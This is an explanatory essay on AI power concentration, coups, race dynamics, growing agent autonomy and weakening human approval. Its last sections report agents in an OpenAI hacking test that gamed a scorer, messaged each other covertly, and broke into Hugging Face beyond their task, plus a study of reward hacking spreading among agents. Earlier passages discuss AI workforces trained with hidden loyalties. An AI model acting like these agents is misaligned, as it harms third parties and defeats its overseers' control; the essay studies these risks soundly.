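Some critics worry that work on any AI tool speeds up AI in general and so brings its dangers closer. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the tool. An automated negotiator, for example, is far from the core of AI research. It might attract investment to AI, but it might also draw talented people away from making models more capable, and the net effect is probably tiny.

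The worry is more serious for automated research, and Forethought accepts that any general acceleration is a downside. It replies that people should compare the benefit of having the tool earlier with the benefit of having more time to prepare. It adds that the tool will probably be worth it in some circumstances, however much someone dislikes faster AI progress. This reply is reasonable but weak, because it doesn't identify those circumstances. In the worked example, a project that brings the defence forward by six months breaks even if it also brings the danger forward by six months. Nobody can currently measure either number for automated safety research.

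Another objection is that companies would build these tools anyway. If a forecasting system is valuable, somebody will sell one, so a charity that builds it first may only displace a business. Better AI might also make today's work trivial to repeat. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* says that, as AI takes over research and development, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to quickly build strong tools for understanding.

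The appendices accept much of this but argue that markets can take a year or two to adjust, and that a temporary lead is valuable if it comes at a critical moment. They recommend choosing tools that markets neglect, or work that AI will be slow to automate, such as experiments that have to wait for biological processes.

Evidence from software security supports this reply. Anthropic sold businesses a tool for finding and fixing software flaws, and customers repaired more than 2,100 in three weeks. Over a somewhat longer period, open-source maintainers repaired 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The comparison is loose, because the businesses were fixing their own code and not all their flaws were serious. But it suggests that the market protects paying customers sooner than it protects widely used software that few people pay for. PHP is an example of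 such software, and Whittaker describes its foundation as badly underfunded.

The hardest objection is that attackers will use the same tools. The appendices don't answer it directly. They say Forethought would rather speed up good tools than slow down bad ones because a group can build a useful tool without permission, whereas delaying a technology requires many competitors to hold back. But attackers don't need permission either. When a tool could help both sides equally, speeding it up gains nothing unless defenders get it earlier or make better use of it.

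Defenders have some advantages in software. They can scan code before releasing it, when most attackers have no copy, and a flaw they remove then never needs an emergency fix. Anthropic hopes such work will eventually give defenders a permanent lead. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to repair the flaws and get the repairs onto every machine. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will probably need the most advanced tools. The more of them get access, the harder it will be to keep the same tools from attackers.

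## Is it safer if a few or many get powerful AI first?

To keep a dangerous tool from attackers, somebody has to decide who gets it. Anthropic made that decision for Mythos when it gave software defenders the model first. A system that could also plan a military campaign or help design a virus could be very dangerous whether few or many people had it. A few people with sole access might use it to take power over everyone else, and if millions had it, one of them might use it to kill on an enormous scale.

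"Few" and "many" can refer to the developers of AI or to its users. One company could build the only powerful model and sell it worldwide, or twenty companies could each build one and keep it to themselves.

### AI-enabled coups

Coups have needed soldiers and officials to join in, or at least to stand aside. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do their work instead. The report describes three ways a small group might use AI to seize a state.

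One danger is a workforce of AI systems openly loyal to a leader. A president might order the army to train its drones to obey the president rather than the law. If the president then told the drones to surround parliament, they would do so as designed. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that armies might deploy such systems in a hurry if they feared losing to a rival.

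Hidden loyalties would be harder to notice. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to serve them secretly while it appeared to behave normally. If that model helped build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and the armed forces might eventually use one. 80,000 Hours thinks outsiders would find such a loyalty especially hard to detect if the company's AI were far better than their own.

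A group with exclusive access to a much better AI system than anyone else's might use it to hack military computers or plan a takeover, without needing to tamper with the system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives the example of a company executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted use of their company's next model. The paper is about internal deployment, an AI developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones that outsiders may not know exist.

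All three routes reduce the number of people who have to agree. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and anyone who depends on a workforce that large has to persuade its members that the work is at least acceptable. A person can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Suppose, for illustration, that each helper has a 5% chance of exposing a plot. The plot then has about a 77% chance of staying secret with five helpers, but about 0.6% with 100 (0.95¹⁰⁰).

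This check was never complete. According to 80,000 Hours, a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Research discussed in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) suggests that visible signs of control influence whether military units comply, so AI that could fake those signs might help plotters even in an army of humans. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies, so there are few past cases from which to judge how much AI would change that.

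### The 23% estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous piece in Forethought's newsletter from November 2026, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future.

That figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold would put the total probability of these routes at about 11.5%. Power could also become concentrated if one of the conditions fails, but the estimate doesn't cover that.

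Heads of government play a part in more than half of this risk. The two largest routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total. nonplus keeps this figure low mainly because the government could notice the company's growing power and step in. This is plausible, but internal deployment could make it difficult for the government to notice in time.

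The ranges around these figures are wide. nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. The model may make those estimates more consistent, but it adds no independent evidence for them.

The 23% is also not an estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe, because 25 people might rule well. 80,000 Hours is unconvinced by the hopeful arguments that AI might create so much wealth that people without power live comfortably, and that rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to repress anyone. It argues that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and that rulers with nothing to fear could ignore everyone else's interests whenever those became inconvenient.

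Such a regime could also be very hard to remove. Strikes would achieve nothing if AI did all the work. AI systems might also preserve a dictator's values indefinitely after the dictator's death, which would turn a bad regime into an existential catastrophe.

There are also reasons to expect power to stay spread out. Most powerful people would lose if a small group took over, so they have good reason to resist a takeover. If AI speeds up AI research only a little, perhaps no developer will gain a large lead. Plotters might hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them, although that deterrent disappears if alignment is solved, as nonplus assumes.

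### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument against spreading dangerous capabilities widely. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world with different physics, where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

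In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments would try to keep the method secret, but other scientists would work it out. Governments might then ban glass and seize batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would destroy many cities, and the survivors would live under constant police surveillance. In his pessimistic version, societies would break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

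He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve problems that need global cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

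Bostrom's definition of "devastation" includes events less severe than existential catastrophe, such as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He regards whether the hypothesis is true as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The hypothesis covers technology in general, but AI makes it more pressing if, as AI Impacts argues, a few people could use AI to do what once took many. A terrorist would then need fewer virologists, just as someone plotting to seize power would need fewer soldiers.

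Wide access to a powerful AI tool increases the number of people who might try to cause a catastrophe with it. If N people have the tool and each has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, the risk is about 0.1% with a thousand users and about 63% with a million. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that users are identical and act independently. Safeguards in the model, a lack of laboratory skill and good public defences would all lower p, perhaps by a great deal.

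Wide access also equips more defenders. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that people need broad access to AI to defend critical infrastructure. The troubles with PHP give this some support, because many small organisations had to protect their own servers. The argument is weaker for pandemics, because if a million people had an excellent biology model, one of them might be able to use it to start an outbreak, but the others could not use it to vaccinate themselves.

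Bostrom thinks full protection against technologies of this kind would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world, but such surveillance would be extremely useful to a dictator. He also suggests less drastic, partial remedies, such as having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody could simply buy a machine and make it at home.

### How long exclusive access lasts

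An AI company can similarly let customers use its model over the internet while watching for misuse. This works only until somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model.

Open-weight models currently take months to catch up with closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared their benchmark scores with those of the best closed models available to the public. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for cybersecurity in October.

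Raschka's comparison starts from public models, so it leaves out any time a developer uses a model internally before release. If only a company's staff can use a model for the four months before its release, and an open-weight equivalent follows three months after release, the company controls access for seven months.

Seven months would be enough time to repair a lot of software, but probably not to prepare the world for new kinds of pathogen. Holding a model back therefore helps most when defenders know what to do with the time. It also has a clear advantage when the danger is uncertain, because a company can release a model later but can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

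Seven months also seems a short time to take over a country. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a country or company might turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. The leader could buy up rare minerals and sites for power stations before others saw their importance, file huge numbers of patents, or shape regulations in its favour.

The same lead would also matter more if AI greatly sped up AI research. If research ran ten times as fast, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the old pace. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other, and warns that such a speedup would make the situation especially precarious.

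### A model of the race

Close competition may prevent any one company from dominating, but it gives every company a reason to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

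In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and the extra danger in those cases lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The team has no reason to change s when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en).

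Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where every team knows all the teams' capabilities. In the second case, the strongest team wins, and its safety, which can't exceed 1, depends on its lead over the runner-up.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster for small μ | Risk of disaster for larger μ |
|---|---|---|---|
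| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Only its own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

With enmity at 0.5, the equations give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
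|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More competitors usually make disaster more likely. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. A team with no rivals would have no reason to take risks, so a monopoly is safest in this model.

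Reducing enmity between teams also helps. When no team knows its own or any other team's capability, the risk depends only on the product of enmity and the number of teams, so halving either has the same effect. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. The teams are safest when they know least about each other's progress. This complicates transparency, because outsiders may need the same information to notice a planned coup.

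The model leaves out most of what worries people about monopolies. If the winner builds an AI that works perfectly and uses it to rule the world, that is a success in the model. The harm to everyone else appears only in the enmity term, e, and only as far as rival teams care about it. The prospect of concentrated power could still make the race itself more dangerous, because teams that expect the winner to dominate them will have high enmity and take more risks.

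The model also leaves out governments that could step in, theft of AI systems, and customers who might misuse the AI. Its case for fewer developers therefore doesn't extend to having fewer users. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as assuming the same enmity between every pair of teams and analyzing only the equilibrium rather than how the race develops over time.

Some people concerned about AI safety want well-meaning companies to race ahead, use their lead to make the technology safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan is in practice the same as an openly domineering plan to win the race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys speed up.

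When everyone's capability is public, the model supports part of the plan, because the winner's safety rises with its lead. But if rivals speed up in response, the lead may not grow at all. A lead long enough to let a company be careful might also let it seize power, and everyone else would have to trust it to be careful instead.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the race model, whoever builds an AI system controls it. In practice, a developer and a powerful customer may both claim the right to set limits on its use.

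Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026. Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

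The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

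Research on coups helps explain why both sides have a point. If an army depends on a model that its developer can still alter, the developer could give the model a hidden loyalty or disable it in a crisis. An official who accepts no limits could build an AI workforce that obeys any order. Political scientists have long observed that rulers both need and fear their armed forces. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds that AI makes the state more capable but makes its leaders depend on the companies that provide the technology.

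Competition makes a developer's refusal less effective, because the leading companies are only months apart and a government that one of them turns down may be able to buy a similar model from another. The rivalry that stops a single company from dominating also makes it easier for a head of government to get around a company's limits. A law that bound every supplier and every department would be harder to get around than one company's contract.

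### Sharing access and oversight

Most proposals try to give more people a check on powerful AI without giving everyone the most dangerous capabilities. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best systems widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors. For example, if the president's staff had an AI system that could find loopholes in any law, Congress would have one too. But each additional holder gives thieves another target, and whoever chooses the trusted parties might choose their own allies.

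Bostrom's monitored DNA providers are an example of a narrower approach, in which customers get a product or an answer but never the equipment that could produce something more dangerous. This may work well against terrorists, but it does little to prevent a coup, because it leaves the provider in full control.

States have traditionally protected themselves from coups by dividing their armed forces into separate bodies that can resist each other. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* applies this idea to computing and argues that dividing systems is useful only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Using AI systems from three suppliers would not make an army safer if all three systems ran in the same company's data centres.

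The proposals sometimes conflict. Merging developers, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend, would ease the race but leave fewer independent companies to check each other. 80,000 Hours leans towards spreading power more widely, with proposals to build data centres in democracies outside the United States and to write contracts that keep any one party from gaining too much influence.

Oversight can help without giving anyone a new capability. 80,000 Hours recommends that auditors test models for hidden loyalties, that companies disclose how they use their most capable systems, and that the law protect employees who report wrongdoing. These audits could also reduce the risk of AI takeover by revealing goals that a model had acquired by accident.

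Current US arrangements fall well short of this. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the commitments leave audits to the companies' own boards and give no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. In December the White House announced that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

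Giving the government more power over AI companies would address part of that objection, but 80,000 Hours warns that it could also make it easier for officials to seize power. If nonplus is right that most of the risk involves heads of government, overseers who answer only to the president would guard mainly against the smaller risk, from companies. Legislatures, courts and independent auditors would need enough access to check the president's use of AI as well as the companies'.

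## How does an AI tool gain power, and how much do such tools hold now?

Rules about who may have a powerful AI tool don't determine how much its users let it decide. Most AI tools gain power in small steps, each of which can seem sensible to the people taking it. By late 2026, many software developers had taken most of these steps with coding agents. The evidence for other kinds of work is more limited, but it suggests people there still supervise AI closely.

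### From advice to dependence

Suppose the company that runs a national power grid buys an AI system to help balance supply and demand. At first the system only suggests which power stations to run the next day, and engineers compare the suggestion with their own plan. After a good year the engineers stop making their own plan and depart from the system's advice only when something looks odd. Next the system writes the orders to the power stations and an engineer approves each one. Later it sends the orders itself while engineers watch. Ten years on, the company can't do without the system, because the engineers who could balance the grid by hand have retired and the grid now includes a million home batteries that no human team could coordinate.

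Trust matters most at the start. Checking good advice takes time and seldom turns up a mistake, so people check less. The next step saves time, because approving an order is quicker than writing one. Once the system can respond to a fault within a second, the minute an engineer needs to approve the response becomes the main delay, which is a reason to drop the approval. A grid company has few competitors, but a trading firm or an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. The last step can happen without anyone deciding on it, because skills fade when people don't use them and the company keeps adding equipment that only the system can manage.

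The early steps are easy to reverse. After a bad blackout the company could bring back approvals the same day, and a regulator or an insurer could insist on it. Undoing the last step would take years of training and rebuilding. The company could keep that option open by having engineers run part of the grid by hand a few days a year, but it would be paying for drills it might never need.

### The argument over tools and agents

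In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that even very advanced AI could be limited to giving advice. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his criticism that the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI, had neglected the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. In this debate a "tool" only advises, which is narrower than the usual meaning of an AI tool. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, change the settings or ignore the suggestion.

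Karnofsky described tool AIs and agent AIs as two-step procedures. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then explains the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can turn an agent into a tool by changing the second. Karnofsky thought such a tool could be extremely useful and far safer than an agent, because nothing in its instructions would give it a reason to trick anyone.

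In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) recalled guessing that AI experts had strong reasons for not being concerned about AI risk, and that the tool–agent distinction might be one of them. As he got to know the field, he became less confident that the experts had such reasons, though the distinction itself could still be sound.

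*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016) argues that competition will turn tools into agents whatever their designers prefer. Part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If human review takes a fraction h of the original time and everything else becomes k times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/(h + (1 − h)/k) times as fast. The speedup never exceeds 1/h, however large k gets.

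For example, suppose a job takes an hour, including six minutes of human review. Dropping the review would save a tenth of the time. If AI then does the other 54 minutes of work in 54 seconds, the job takes 6.9 minutes, and dropping the review would make it almost eight times as fast. The review takes no longer than before, but faster AI has given people a much stronger reason to drop it.

In Gwern's account of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. At that point, a human supervisor may introduce more errors than they correct.

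Gwern also expected agents to be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to learn from, or how long to spend on a problem, will often learn more than one that takes whatever people give it. An agent can also just answer questions, so in principle it can do anything a tool can. This reasoning covers only performance, and some buyers will accept slightly worse results if it means fewer accidents. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent, so developers can't count on getting a docile tool even if they want one.

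In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that developers could reach superhuman results by combining many services, each with a bounded task and resources. One service might propose new drugs and another might predict their side effects. People on both sides of the debate had often assumed that highly capable AI would be a single mind pursuing goals. Drexler thought developers could still build agents, but as one product among many, "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress" (quoted in *Comprehensive AI Services*, EA Forum). If Drexler is right, people could have most of the benefits of advanced AI without letting any one system accumulate much power.

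### How much autonomy people give agents

Agents spread quickly from 2025, so researchers could check some of these expectations. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of about a million single actions, such as running a program or sending a message, by agents that customers had built on Claude. It also used records of whole working sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The researchers couldn't read the records directly because of privacy rules, so they had Claude classify them.

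At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes both patterns to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving every action.

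That explanation is plausible, but some interruptions have little to do with oversight. In 17% of them the user stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 32% the user supplied missing information or a correction. Experienced users may also be enthusiasts who trusted the agent more from the start. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day.

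Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of independent work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, measured by the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded. The increase was smooth and did not jump when Anthropic released better models, which suggests that existing models could already work more autonomously than people let them. Anthropic calls this gap a "deployment overhang". Anthropic's internal use provides further evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

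It is harder to say how large the overhang is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The typical turn in Claude Code lasted only about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. These figures aren't directly comparable, because METR measured task difficulty in human hours and a model may finish the same task much faster. Still, if there is any overhang, agents could gain a lot of power without a new model, simply because users gave them more autonomy.

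Customers mostly gave agents modest authority in early 2026. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering. The riskier groups included agents retrieving patients' medical records, and the more independent ones included agents trading cryptocurrency, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. The study covers only Anthropic's models, and a customer's staff may have checked an agent's work later without Anthropic seeing it.

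### When approval becomes a habit

In August 2026 Anthropic set Claude Code to act without human approval by default for individual and team subscribers. An automated check now reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other apps.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with evidence that human approval had become close to a formality. Users approved 97% of requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, the organisers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when people use it for longer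 tasks. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the decline during a session is what one would expect if testers had stopped reading the requests.

It can be reasonable for a user to skip these reviews. A review is worth its cost if that cost is less than the chance that an action is harmful, multiplied by the loss it would cause and the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch. Suppose, hypothetically, that one action in 10,000 would cost a developer $10,000. At the testers' detection rate of 13.6%, a review prevents about 14 cents of loss on average. Ten seconds of the developer's time at $60 an hour costs about 17 cents, so the developer saves money by skipping the review. If the same action would also do $1 million of damage to other people, a review would be worth nearly $14 to everyone combined, but the developer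 would still save money by skipping it. Users who each make a reasonable choice for themselves could therefore delegate far too much overall.

These results fit Gwern's prediction better than Karnofsky's. Developers can still separate advice from action, as Karnofsky said, because the same model can describe a plan or carry it out. But many users choose the version that acts, and the company has now made that the default. In Karnofsky's favour, users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. People seem to judge a readable proposal more carefully than a stream of technical requests, although many of the rejections may be a matter of taste.

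The pressures Gwern describes have had less effect outside software so far, and few company departments in the Wharton survey let an agent finish a task without approval at each step. Programmers have come closer to depending on AI. In a study of sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, many times as long as senior executives in the four-country survey of firms spent using AI. Half a working week would be a lot to give up, but the figure doesn't show that these programmers have lost the ability to work without the tool.

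### Letting a chatbot judge

Programmers can often test an agent's work by running it, but a judgement about whether a friend is lying or whether to end a marriage is harder to test. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the consumer version of Claude, from a week in December 2025, for signs that people were leaving such judgements to AI. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

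One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. The ratings measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. In a validation test, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

| What the conversation could lead to | An example of the severe level | How common the severe level was |
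|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements that aren't the user's own | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Actions that don't fit the user's values | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |

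Less severe cases were much more common on some subjects than on others. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In one recurring pattern, people asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent the text almost word for word and came straight back for the next message. Some users later said they regretted sending these messages because the words hadn't sounded like their own.

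Sharma and colleagues also rated users' dependency on Claude, from treating it as one resource among many to being unable to get through a day without it. The severe level occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000 but fewer than about one in 300. This is the closest available measure of how indispensable AI is, but it covers only individuals, many of them probably in distress. It would not count institutions that depend on AI, such as a finance ministry that could no longer draft a budget without it.

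Users gave up more judgement in conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and they gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Training chatbots on such ratings may therefore reward them for taking over decisions. Among rated conversations, moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the kinds of people leaving ratings may have changed.

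### Power granted and power taken

In all of these cases, people gave the AI system its influence, even if they hardly noticed doing so. A system can also take power by gaining access or control that nobody in charge has agreed to. People can usually withdraw power they have granted, as long as they can still manage without the system, but they have to discover that a system has taken power before they can try to remove it.

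The most serious known example happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was measuring how well several models could hack, with many of its usual safeguards switched off. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a model with no customers caused a serious breach at another company.

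METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers, gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected passwords for other internal systems. They also got into four accounts at other online services. Agents then gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters between 13 and 19 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruders had tampered with its public models and datasets.

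The agents were trying to cheat in the hacking test. Many had impossible tasks and searched for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the aim as stealing solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Most already had an answer that the real scorer would have accepted, but they carried on because they thought the scorer was stricter than it was. METR also found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in anyway.

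Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day and announced the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had identified whose agents were responsible. On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI set off an investigation, and staff began stopping the tests. OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It deactivated and encrypted the research model and paused part of the training of its newest models. In late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

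OpenAI could have stopped this sooner. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't grasp what this meant. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

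METR's independence had limits. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the questions with METR. It could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that OpenAI made no other important removals without the report noting them. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and depended heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

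The agents in the incident had both kinds of power. OpenAI granted them a great deal of computing time and removed safeguards, and they took the rest themselves. How dangerous a model is can depend heavily on how its developer uses it. In later tests, giving the agents' model the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

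The agents were much better at gaining access than at keeping it. Within days Hugging Face had rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords, and the agents had accumulated nothing that lasted. They were trying to get a test score, so they had little reason to hide from people or hold on to what they had. One of METR's investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

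The attack also exposes a weakness in Drexler's proposal. OpenAI had set up something close to bounded services, with thousands of separate agents each given one narrow task. The agents organised themselves into a larger system with its own division of labour, in which one agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Another held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Many bounded services may still be safer than one powerful agent, but only if the boundaries between them hold when the services try to get past them.

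### Cheating that spreads

Some agents refused to take part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns against assuming that the group corrupted them. An agent would probably not have found the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

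An experiment can separate these explanations by controlling what each agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents got programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. They could report the fault, or they could pass the test by cheating, which their instructions forbade. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

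A third of team members cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code that passes the tests is accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. Agents may also copy partly because a teammate's cheat shows them how to pass a test that honest code fails.

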